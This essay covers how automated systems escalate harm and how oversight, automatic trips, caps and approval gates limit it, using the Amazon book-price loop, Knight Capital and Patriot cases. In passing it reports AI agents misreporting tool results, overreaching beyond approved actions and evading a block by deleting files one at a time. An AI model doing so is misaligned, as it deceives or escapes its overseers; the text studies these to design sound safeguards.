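# Human oversight, fail-safes and bounded optimisation: keeping automated systems from escalating harm

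## How automated systems escalate harm, and three ways to limit it

Automated systems set prices, balance power grids, dose drugs, grade exams and answer customers without a person carrying out each decision or action. A small fault in such a system can grow into a large harm before anyone corrects it. Human oversight, fail-safes and bounded optimisation are three ways to limit this harm. With human oversight, people watch the system and can step in. A fail-safe puts the system into a less harmful state without waiting for them. Bounded optimisation restricts in advance how far, or by what means, the system may pursue its goal.

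An accident on Amazon in the spring of 2011 illustrates much of the problem. A researcher in the lab of Michael Eisen, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, went to buy a spare copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology. Amazon listed fifteen used copies, from $35.54, and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) described reloading the page until he found the pattern. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of a rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Both prices kept rising until 18 April, when bordeebook's peaked at $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed, to $134.97.

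Each rule made some sense alone. A seller with a copy in stock wants to charge slightly less than its competitors. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy and planned to buy one elsewhere if it received an order, so it had to charge enough to cover the purchase. Together, the rules multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, in every round, which doubles a price in just under three rounds. If the climb began at around $135, the price it later fell back to, it took some 51 rounds to reach the peak, or about seven weeks at one round a day. Eisen's lab noticed it only ten rounds before the peak. As Eisen points out, any two multipliers will do this if their product is greater than 1. Against profnath's discount, a mark-up of 0.2% would have been enough.

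### Routes of escalation

Harm escalates when it grows faster than the people or mechanisms in place correct it, so even slow-growing harm can escalate. The book's price changed only once a day, which left plenty of time to fix it, but it passed $20 million, apparently because nobody at either seller was checking it.

Automated systems escalate harm most obviously through speed. In 2012, Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost $440 million in 45 minutes. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) treats this case as typical of failures that happen too fast for any human check.

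An automated system can spread harm by repeating an error, even if it works slowly. Software with a misread rule built in gets every affected file wrong in the same way, whereas a clerk who misreads the rule gets only some wrong. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (European Data Protection Supervisor, 2025) reports that in 2020 the UK exams regulator Ofqual applied one algorithm to a whole year's grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. A grade below the teacher's prediction is not necessarily wrong, but any flaw in the method affected every school at once.

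The bookselling loop is an example of positive feedback, in which a system's output returns as input and each pass enlarges the error. Harm can also spread from one connected system to the next without returning, as when an infrastructure controller responds automatically to an odd sensor reading and causes outages downstream. Something similar happens inside an AI agent, an AI model that uses tools to take a series of actions with little supervision. Agents sometimes invent a tool or misreport what a tool returned, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how the consequences carry through the later steps of the plan.

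The last route is over-pursuit of a proxy objective, the measurable target that stands in for what the designers want. Profnath presumably wanted to sell a book, but its software was set to keep the price slightly below the rival's, and it met that target every day as the prices climbed.

Most real failures combine more than one of these routes. Speed makes every other route worse. At one round a minute, the two pricing rules would have raised the price from $135 to $23.7 million in under an hour.

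Srivastava and Sah give a formula that helps to show where a safeguard can act:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails on a given decision. P(H | F, A) is the probability that the failure turns into harm, given the level of automation A, and E[S | H] is the average severity of the harm. Better testing and more accurate models reduce P(F). Oversight and automatic stops reduce the chance that a bad output takes effect, but do not change P(F). Srivastava and Sah believe that organisations spend too much on improving the model and too little on oversight. They may well be right, but they support this with only a derivation and one illustrative case, and they say the framework still needs empirical validation.

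The formula also has two gaps when applied to escalating harm. First, it counts loss per decision, so it doesn't distinguish scattered errors from repeated ones. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases. If each case has an independent 1% chance of error, about 100 will go wrong. If there is instead a 1% chance of a single fault that affects every case, the expected number is still 100, but the actual number is either zero or 10,000. Second, Srivastava and Sah's calculations treat severity as independent of the level of automation. When harm compounds, severity depends on how long the fault runs, which depends a good deal on whether anyone is there to notice it.

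### Linear and compounding harm

Some faults do damage at a steady rate. If a billing system overcharges the same number of customers every hour, the total harm is the hourly harm multiplied by the number of hours until somebody stops it. Other faults compound, so the more harm they have done, the faster they do more. If two faults each cost $1,000 in the first hour, one might go on costing $1,000 an hour while the total cost of the other doubles every hour.

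| Stopped after | Steady fault: total | One more hour adds | Doubling fault: total | One more hour adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 2 hours | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 5 hours | $5,000 | $1,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| 10 hours | $10,000 | $1,000 | $512,000 | $512,000 |

A fault that does damage at a steady rate adds the same amount each hour, but if the rate doubles every hour, each hour adds about as much damage as all the earlier hours combined. Responding in five hours instead of ten halves the damage from the steady fault and prevents about 97% of the damage from the doubling one.

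In the first two rows, the different kinds of fault have identical totals, so a person on duty who looks only at the running total after one or two hours cannot yet tell which kind it is. The book's price also rose slowly at first. A round at the start of the climb added about $36, and the last round before the peak added about $5 million. No process compounds forever, because eventually the money runs out or the fault has reached everyone it can. An asking price has no such ceiling, which is partly why this one rose so high, but it did little damage because nobody has to buy at that price.

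### What each safeguard would have done

The EDPS defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system's operation, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use "oversight" more narrowly, for governance and for review after the event. They call it "control" when someone constrains the system beforehand or in real time. The broader sense is usual in regulation, but their distinction is useful because watching a system does not prevent anything unless the watcher can also act on it.

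Somebody evidently noticed the pricing loop on or before 19 April and ended it. A weekly look at the page would have shown the more expensive copy at about $710 after the first week and $3,800 after the second. Such a check takes seconds, but the two sellers had over 8,000 and over 125,000 customer ratings from the previous year, so each presumably had a great many listings that would all have needed checking.

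John McDermid, an engineer who directed a research programme on the safety of autonomous systems, argues in the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019) that people can override a system only if they have the time, knowledge and skills to do so. He adds that the knowledge should come from a source other than the system. A profnath employee who saw only the rival's price for the book would have thought $18 million a modest discount. The used copies at $35.54, listed on the same page, were independent evidence that the price was wrong.

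Limited attention also weakens human oversight. Mitchell and colleagues describe AI agents that produce intermediate steps faster than users can review them, and users who approve one request after another until they stop reading. Their position paper uses other people's studies to argue that this is a problem, but it does not measure how large the problem is in any one deployment.

A fail-safe does not depend on anyone's attention. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, defines the term in its online vocabulary, in Electropedia's *fail-safe* (2015), as "capable of preserving safety in the case of failure". A note adds that the safe conditions should be defined for the particular application. NIST's *fail safe*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, more specifically describes a way of terminating a system's functions that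 prevents damage when a failure occurs or is detected. The Commission's definition is better to design by, because termination is sometimes dangerous. A car at speed has to keep driving until it can pull over, and a ship may have to sail on for days to reach port.

Stopping is easy for a bookseller, whose software could freeze the price or withdraw the listing whenever the price changed abnormally. Engineers call this a trip, an automatic stop that occurs when a measured value crosses a set threshold. Stock exchanges have one that suspends trading in a share when its price leaves a defined range.

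A trip needs a signal that it can detect, and that signal can be hard to choose. Each round of the pricing loop raised the price by 26.8%, so a trip set to fire at a rise of 30% in a day would never have fired, even as the price reached $23.7 million. A trip set to fire when the price had tripled within a month would have fired on the fifth round, at about $440. But it would sometimes also fire when a price had risen for a good reason, such as a book winning a prize and the remaining copies becoming scarce. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) raises the same difficulty for monitoring AI agents, which needs a signal that separates bad actions from unusual ones. Feedback can also hide the signal. Manheim and Homewood mention predictive policing, where the data that a system's own decisions generate can mask its errors.

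In this case, bounded optimisation would have meant a price cap. With a limit of $1,000, bordeebook's software would have reached the cap on the ninth round. Both copies would then have stayed at about $1,000, which is still far too much for the book. A cap at either seller would have been enough to limit both prices. The cap's great advantage over a trip is that it works even if no person or system recognises that something has gone wrong. This is why designers rely on built-in limits where events move too fast for people. Manheim and Homewood give the example of controlling a fuel injector pump.

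A cap needs a bound that somebody knows in advance. A thousand dollars is generous for a textbook but too low for a dealer in rare manuscripts, so a seller of both needs a different limit for each, or a rule for setting one. Manheim and Homewood argue that limits suffice without human oversight only if the designers have formalised all the relevant systems and every scenario in which the limits have to apply. That is routine for a pump but much harder for a system whose tasks and surroundings keep changing, where some human judgement has to cover the cases that the limits miss. Designers can also use a less crude bound that restricts how hard a system optimises a proxy objective, which matters when no single output looks outrageous.

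### In the loop and on the loop

A person is "in the loop" if they must approve each action, and "on the loop" if the system acts unless they intervene. The simplest way to tell the two apart is to imagine the person away from the desk. The system would stop if they were in the loop, but would carry on if they were on the loop or had no oversight role at all.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define the difference between a person in the loop and a person on the loop causally. A person in the loop is a "gate", without whose contribution the process produces no effective output. A person on the loop is a "switch", who can stop or redirect a process that otherwise runs without them. By this definition, a system that waits for approval and a system that allows a short time for a veto are different in kind, though older scales of automation place them at adjacent levels.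 If bordeebook had required a person to approve every new price, the book would have stayed at $135 while that person was absent, whereas with a veto window the price would have changed anyway.

One person can have several of these roles with the same machine. Baum and Laux imagine a car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to object. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. The driver can't intervene in the emergency braking, but someone may have adjusted the brakes' sensitivity beforehand. Baum and Laux count such advance settings as a third, "anticipatory" form of being on the loop. In practice, this form of oversight overlaps with setting bounds on the system.

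Keeping a human in the loop gives more control, but it limits the system to the approver's speed, and under a heavy load the approver starts approving requests without checking them. Some agents do stop and ask their users for permission, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* overstates the problem when it calls approval of every action impossible for an agent working through a long task. But a user who has stopped reading the requests still controls whether each action goes ahead without judging whether it should.

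*Humanwashing* (2026) argues that describing a human as in, on or next to "the loop" tells readers little about who controls what, and that many decision systems have no control loop in the engineering sense, because nothing feeds the person's corrections back into the system. A similar problem arose early in the debate over autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2013) applied the label "fully autonomous" to weapons with no human input, and also to weapons that technically had a person on the loop but under supervision so limited that the person was effectively out of it.

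## Working out how fast harm grows and how long there is to stop it

A person on the loop is useful only if harm grows slowly enough for them to step in. A designer therefore needs to know how the system could cause harm, and how quickly, before choosing any safeguard. The trading firm Knight Capital reviewed its controls and judged them adequate the year before it lost a huge sum in 45 minutes. The review did not cover what would happen if the firm's order router malfunctioned.

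### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The router, called SMARS, received "parent" orders from customers and sent "child" orders to the exchanges to fill them. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the ruling that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm, the trouble began with Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left in SMARS. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which could no longer stop by itself.

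In 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched it on. From 27 July, staff copied the new code to the router's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

On 1 August, from about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold short another $3.15 billion.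 It lost over $460 million on these positions, a little more than the figure Srivastava and Sah use.

Senior staff saw positions piling up in one account as soon as the market opened, but could not quickly tell where they came from. The technology team searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which caused flagged orders to start Power Peg on those servers too.

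A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes averages about $10.2 million a minute. The early minutes probably cost less than the later ones, since the failed remedy raised the number of faulty servers from one to eight. The positions give a better idea of the speed, growing by an average of nearly $150 million a minute to reach $6.65 billion. At that rate, the account holding them would have passed its $2 million limit in under a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. Staff followed the positions on a monitoring tool that did not display the limits, gave no alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under a rule that makes brokers control such risks.

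Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally kept using test data after a weekend drill and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### Finding the hazards

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a methodical way of asking that broader question. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed it to find the ways a system could cause harm, including those where no part breaks. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the analysis into four steps.

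In an invented example, a retailer uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent reads each request, looks up the order, decides whether a refund is due and pays it through a payment service. It receives 10,000 requests a day and wrongly pays 0.5% of them, or 50, at an average of €80 each. These ordinary errors cost the retailer €4,000 a day.

The first step is to list losses and hazards. A loss is anything that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable, which for the retailer might be losing money or its customers' trust. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions, and it should be something the designers can control. The engineers of a nuclear plant can control whether it releases radioactive material, though not the wind. The retailer can prevent the agent from paying refunds that are not due, even if customers lie. Negating each hazard gives a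 constraint that the design has to enforce. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about ten hazards at this stage. They also advise against using the word "unsafe" to describe hazards, because it doesn't specify what would make the system unsafe.

Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. Managers set the refund policy and can switch the agent off. The agent sends instructions to the payment service, which returns confirmations. Every controller, human or machine, acts on a "process model", its picture of what it controls, and feedback keeps that picture up to date. Sometimes the diagram alone exposes a flaw, such as a controller without the feedback it needs, or a person who receives warnings but cannot act on them. At Knight, for example, one part of the order system registered that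 the parent orders were complete but did not pass this on to SMARS.

In the third step, the analysts go through each control action and ask when it would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types of unsafe control action. For the action "pay a refund", they are:

- The agent does not pay when a refund is due.
- The agent pays when no refund is due.
- The agent pays too early, too late or in the wrong order, for instance before the warehouse has received the returned goods.
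- The agent stops too soon or goes on too long. A single payment has no duration, so this applies to a run of payments, which might continue after the agent has dealt with every request.

Each entry must state the context that makes the action unsafe, because paying a refund is usually right. Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete, but an analyst can still overlook a dangerous context within any type. They also tell analysts to list an unsafe action even if a safeguard against it already exists, since the safeguard may not work.

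The last step is to explain how each unsafe action could happen and how a correct action could fail to take effect. For example, the agent might pay a refund twice because the first confirmation never arrived. Or a manager might switch the agent off in time, but the payment service might still process thousands of instructions already in its queue. Thomas (2025) set out a more formal procedure for this step in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, partly because beginners may get stuck on it and partly to help reviewers spot gaps in a finished set of scenarios.

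In older methods, such as failure modes and effects analysis, analysts consider how each component of a system could fail, one at a time. This works well when the components fail more or less independently, but it misses accidents in which every component does what its designers specified. Leveson and Thomas describe an example from a car ferry service in Washington State. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. The ferries' motion triggered the device, and the service came to a standstill because the cars could not leave until tow trucks arrived.

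Spacecraft can fail in the same way. NASA's Mars Polar Lander had sensors in its legs to detect touchdown, but the legs triggered false signals as they unfolded. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, traces an accident of this kind to software that worked as designed but had a wrong model of the process it was controlling.

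Safeguards need the same analysis as the systems they protect. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after landing but are dangerous in the air, so the software on one aircraft blocked them until the wheels were carrying weight and spinning fast enough. When it landed on a very wet runway, its wheels slid across the water, so the software kept the reversers locked and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

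Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison STPA found everything the older methods found, and more, at a lower cost. They are not neutral judges, and their handbook cites workshop presentations instead of giving the evidence. The accidents are better evidence for the method, because they show what inspecting the parts separately would miss. For anyone dealing with escalation, a limitation of STPA is that it doesn't supply the timings. In the handbook's main example, an aircraft's automatic brakes have to engage within "TBD" seconds of touchdown, and the engineers must find the number themselves.

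### The time budget

The time budget runs from the start of a fault to the point at which the harm becomes unacceptable. A safeguard is fast enough only if

detection time + decision time + action time < time budget

The refund agent normally receives about seven requests a minute. Suppose a fault could make it pay 2,000 refunds a minute. At €80 each, the retailer would lose €160,000 a minute, and if staff took 15 minutes to notice and stop the agent, the loss would be €2.4 million. Ordinary errors would take 600 days to cost that much. If the retailer could accept losing at most €80,000, staff would have 30 seconds to notice and stop the agent, which is too short if they look at a dashboard only every few minutes.

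A retailer prepared to lose ten times as much would have ten times as long to stop this fault, because it does damage at a steady rate. If the harm compounds so that the loss doubles every hour, accepting ten times the loss gains only about 3.3 hours, however much time there was originally.

Srivastava and Sah also treat detection speed and kill-switch delay as quantities designers can measure and improve. However, their framework scores a system's authority to decide, the difficulty of overriding it and the slowness of detection, then rates its automation by the highest of the three scores. A system that acts without approval gets the maximum score for authority, so a faster stop doesn't change its rating. Adding up the times is more useful for such a system because the total reflects every second saved.

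Detection time starts with the fault, not the first visible symptom, so it is easy to underestimate. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together. Half of the errors occurred in the first 18% of the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error turned up before the failure, but in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An AI model annotated the runs, and the sample contains only failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents catch their errors in time. Still, as with Knight's 97 emails, warning signs were often present but unused, and a warning shortens detection time only if a person or mechanism responds to it.

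### How soon to count on people

Nuclear engineers estimate cautiously how fast people will respond to a fault. The plant has to stay safe for a set period afterwards, often 30 minutes, even if the operators do nothing.

In the UK, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects this of nuclear facilities in general, though the operator of a simpler plant can argue for an exception. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) advises its inspectors that safety systems should start automatically in any fast-acting fault, typically one that needs a response within 30 minutes. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) has a similar rule for reactors, and requires a justification for any design that relies on operators to act sooner. WENRA counts the time from the event that sets off the fault, whereas ONR counts it from when the operators receive an indication of the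 fault. WENRA's *Safety Reference Level for Existing Reactors 2020* (2021) describes such rules as practices that its members expect in their own countries. World Nuclear News' *Regulators group responds to Fukushima* reports that the regulators of 17 countries agreed to the version that followed the Fukushima accident.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which publishes standards but does not regulate plants, gives as examples 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere on the site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also considered setting criteria for operators' safety actions, but its staff closed the issue after concluding that other measures, including better training and licensing of operators, had dealt with the concern (*Item B-17 Criteria Safety Related Operator Actions*).

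ONR bases its rule on the premise that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when they are stressed, face many alarms and do not yet understand what has happened. It acknowledges that the 30-minute figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need, so the figure is a convention that a retailer or a bank has no reason to copy. But the premise applies much more widely. At Knight, for example, staff removed the working code from seven servers within 45 minutes of the market's opening, while still trying to find the fault.

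Under the rule, operators may start a safety system before it starts automatically, or step in if it fails. But they should not be able to switch off a safety system that is working properly while the plant still needs it.

ONR also sets out a timeline for checking a claim that people will act in time. Operators have to finish their task before the last moment at which the safety system can start and still make the plant safe. That moment comes well before the harm, because the system needs time to work. The refund agent's payment queue is similar, since money keeps leaving after someone presses the button.

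People can respond faster than the rule assumes when the task is simple enough. ONR gives the example of a crane driver, who is already at the controls, can recognise the few possible faults, and always responds by stopping. A manager who hears a single unmistakable alarm and has a single button to press is in much the same position, but a manager who must first work out why payments have risen needs much longer.

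### Reversibility and the choice of safeguard

The time available to stop harm depends partly on whether anyone can undo it. If the refund agent wrongly turns down a customer, the retailer can apologise and pay a few days later, but if the agent pays the wrong person, the retailer may never get the money back. Knight could sell the shares it had bought by mistake, but only at a loss. Srivastava and Sah expect automation to raise losses more steeply where failures are irreversible, as in robotic surgery, than where someone can correct them, as in content recommendation, but they have not yet measured the difference.

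Restoring the software to an earlier state does not necessarily undo what it did. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failures. They also warn that a restored agent can repeat payments it has already made. When even a single wrong action would do unacceptable and permanent harm, there is no time to stop it, so no form of detection is fast enough.

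The choice of safeguard depends on how fast harm grows and how long there is to stop it. Designers should rely on people when there are minutes or more to act and the situation calls for judgement, and on an automatic stop when there are only seconds and a clear signal distinguishes the fault from normal operation. Hard limits are necessary when the harm is irreversible or the fault may go unseen, because they work even if nobody detects the fault.

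Knight needed different safeguards at different moments. It had 89 minutes between the first email and the opening of the market, long enough for a person to read the message and investigate. Once trading began, only an automatic stop could have acted in time. SMARS was sending out far more orders than the incoming orders justified, which was a clear signal to stop. The $2 million limit could have blocked further orders before anyone understood the fault if Knight had connected it to the router.

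For the refund agent, the four types of unsafe action lead to different safeguards:

| Unsafe action | How fast the harm grows | Can the retailer undo it? | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not pay when a refund is due | Over days, as customers wait and complain | Yes, by paying late | People who review complaints |
| Pays when no refund is due | €4,000 a day at the usual error rate, €40,000 if the rate rises to 5% | Partly, once it finds the errors | A cap on each refund, and people who check a sample |
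| Pays before the goods come back | One refund at a time, often unseen for weeks | Partly | A payment service that refuses to pay until the warehouse has scanned the goods |
| Goes on paying without stopping | €160,000 a minute | Partly | An automatic stop that responds to the number of payments per minute |

The second row shows why the choice of safeguard can't depend only on how fast losses grow. At an error rate of 5%, the retailer would take 60 days to lose €2.4 million, which leaves staff plenty of time to act. But the agent would still pay about as many refunds a minute as before, so the automatic stop in the last row would not trigger. Someone has to check individual refunds to find the fault, and until they do, the cap limits the size of each error.

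Some faults leave only seconds to respond and give no clear signal, and the right limit may be hard to set in advance. In such cases, the designer can slow the system down. If the retailer held every refund for an hour before the money left its account, staff who needed 15 minutes to notice a runaway agent could still cancel all the payments. However, every honest customer would wait an extra hour.

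## Deciding which decisions people make, and staffing them

Holding every refund for an hour gives staff time to cancel a payment, but the retailer still has to decide which refunds a person checks. The agent receives about 420 requests an hour, and spending one minute on each would fill 21 eight-hour shifts a day. Ordinary errors cost €4,000 a day, so catching every one would save only about €190 a shift. Most refunds will have to go out unchecked, and the retailer needs a way to choose which ones to review and enough people to review them.

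### Four ways to involve a person

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at MIT who studied remotely controlled undersea vehicles, divided automation into ten levels. At level 1 a person does all the work. At level 2 the computer suggests a full set of actions, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 only one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first and then informs the person, either always (level 7), on request (level 8) or only when programmed to (level 9). At level 10 it acts without involving anyone.

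The usual forms of oversight sit roughly at levels 5 to 8:

| Arrangement | Level | If nobody responds | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 5 | Nothing happens | Requests pile up, or people approve them unread |
| Veto within a time limit | 6 | The action goes ahead | Time runs out before anyone has a reason to object |
| Monitor and intervene | 7 | The system carries on | Attention fades when nothing happens for hours |
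| Review a sample afterwards | 8 | The system carries on | Errors outside the sample stand |

The fit is loose because the upper levels are ranked by how much the computer reports, but an overseer also needs a way to act on the report. At level 7, one person might have a stop button and another only a log file.

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens applied levels of automation separately to four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The refund agent could look up orders and judge claims by itself, then wait for a person before paying. The approver would see only what the automated stages had found, so human control would be weaker than it looks. Parasuraman and his co-authors judge a design first by its effects on the people involved, including their workload,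 situation awareness, complacency and loss of skills.

Approval suits rare actions that are hard to undo and can wait. It is slow, it tires approvers, and it gives them little influence if they can only say yes or no. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) illustrate this last problem with a route planner in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*. A driver who can only take or ignore the proposed route does what they call "trivial monitoring", because nothing the driver knows enters the calculation. If the program instead asks the driver questions as it plans, the driver can correct a wrong assumption before the program builds on it. For the same reason, someone who approves refunds should be able to change the amount or send the case back with a question, though that takes longer than a minute.

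A veto saves people's time because they need to act only when they disagree. But the system receives no response whether the overseer agrees, has not finished reading or is away.

Someone who monitors the whole operation can notice patterns that aren't visible in any single request, such as a hundred refunds for the same jacket. However, people are bad at watching for very rare events.

Reviewing a sample afterwards takes little staff time and can be done without time pressure. If the retailer checked 200 random refunds a day, one person could do the work in under three and a half hours. Assuming the reviewer recognised every error, they would expect to find one on a normal day and ten if the error rate rose to 5%. The check would reveal the fault but recover little of the money. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this systemic oversight and recommends it alongside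 real-time oversight of single outputs.

People may not sample even when they should. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI model's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about checking borderline grades or areas where the model was weak. Targeted checks find more of the errors that reviewers expect but can miss others, so part of the sample should stay random.

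### Patriot: a minute to object

The US Army's Patriot air defence system has a semi-automatic mode, which needs an operator's approval to fire, and an automatic mode, which fires unless an operator vetoes it. Hawley (2017) recounts in *Patriot Wars* that the designers took the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, contributed to early studies that advised against using the automatic mode for aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use it. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because there was too little time for a person to take part in each step.

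On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both men on board. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had mistaken the aircraft for a missile that homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification equipment had also failed. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

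It is unclear whether the crew gave the order to fire or let the automatic mode run. The British summary refers to the crew's decision, while Hawley blames the Army's reliance on the automatic mode for both of that year's shootings of friendly aircraft. Given its training, the crew would probably have fired in either mode.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before each shot, so they put the launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. This created a kind of approval step. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare, but a battery fired because it was still in automatic mode. The missile's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government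 Executive, 2003) reports that the pilot died. An approval step fails if an operator can give approval without meaning to.

These were two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war, or 18%, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory calls unacceptable. SpaceNews reported that a Pentagon advisory panel thought the system had too much autonomy and its operators had too little say in choosing targets. The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation. This made another mistaken shot less likely, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission to fire.

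A compromise that requires approval to fire at aircraft but allows automatic fire at ballistic missiles would not have saved the F/A-18, because the system had classified it as a ballistic missile. When a system's own classification decides whether a person gets to approve an action, a classification error can also remove that approval step.

In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the US advocacy group ARI asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for time-critical defence. ARI argues that an operator with less time is only a rubber stamp. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, but they had no reason to doubt the screen, and their training had not encouraged them to look for one.

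Most of Hawley's remedies take time. Crews need to learn from experience in which situations the system is unreliable, and to practise on hard cases instead of rote drills. He does not think training removes the problem of staying vigilant, which a US general described to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

### Sorting an agent's actions

An AI agent takes many kinds of action, so one arrangement rarely suits them all. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe an "approval gate" that sorts actions by reversibility and impact. Software first blocks whatever is on a list of forbidden actions, then lets through whatever is on a list of low-risk ones, and sends everything else to a person. A designer can build such a gate as follows:

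1. List the actions by what they affect. "Edit a file" is too broad if one file is a draft and another controls payments.
2. For each action, ask whether anyone could undo it, and whether they would notice the error in time to do so.
3. Estimate the harm from one wrong action, and from a thousand, because an agent may repeat it.
4. Forbid actions that could do severe and permanent harm and that the task does not require. Allow those that are easy to undo and do little damage. Send the rest to a person.
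5. Apply the prohibitions before the permissions, so that a broad permission cannot cancel a prohibition.
6. Count how many requests will reach people each hour. If there are too many, look for ways to make more of the actions reversible.

For an agent that handles refunds and has access to the retailer's files, the result might look like this:

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Automatic | A person approves | Forbidden |
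|---|---|---|---|---|
| File edits | Yes, if there is a backup | Edits to a working copy with a version history | Deleting shared files or changing live software | Changing the agent's own permissions or logs |
| Payments | Partly | Refunds up to €200 to the card that paid for the order | Larger refunds | Payments to an account unconnected with the order |
| Messages to outsiders | No | A standard confirmation to the customer | A freely worded reply in a dispute | Sending one customer's data to another |

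The same type of action appears in all three columns, since the harm depends on the file, the sum or the recipient. Messages are the hardest to sort. An email is easy to send, but it cannot be recalled and may commit the retailer to something. A fixed template helps because a person has approved the wording in advance.

Rules like these can't anticipate everything. Small actions that are harmless one at a time may be dangerous together, so Huang and Zhou add nested limits on the damage an agent can do. Context matters too. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents, then surveyed 115. The practitioners' decisions to grant permission depended on an action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. An agent might have general permission to delete files, but someone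 who asks it to fix a spelling mistake doesn't want it to delete any.

Salerno and colleagues also warn against software that treats repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired. They want users to be able to reject a whole approach as well as a single action. Otherwise, an agent that is not allowed to delete a folder might try to delete the files in it one by one.

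Some evidence weighs against letting users decide which actions need a person's approval. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that participants wrote blocked less overreach than approving actions one by one or having an AI model review them. But in most cases of overreach, a person had explicitly approved the action, so individual approval is hardly a safe alternative. It makes more sense for the designers to write the rules and test them on a record of past actions to see what they would have let through.

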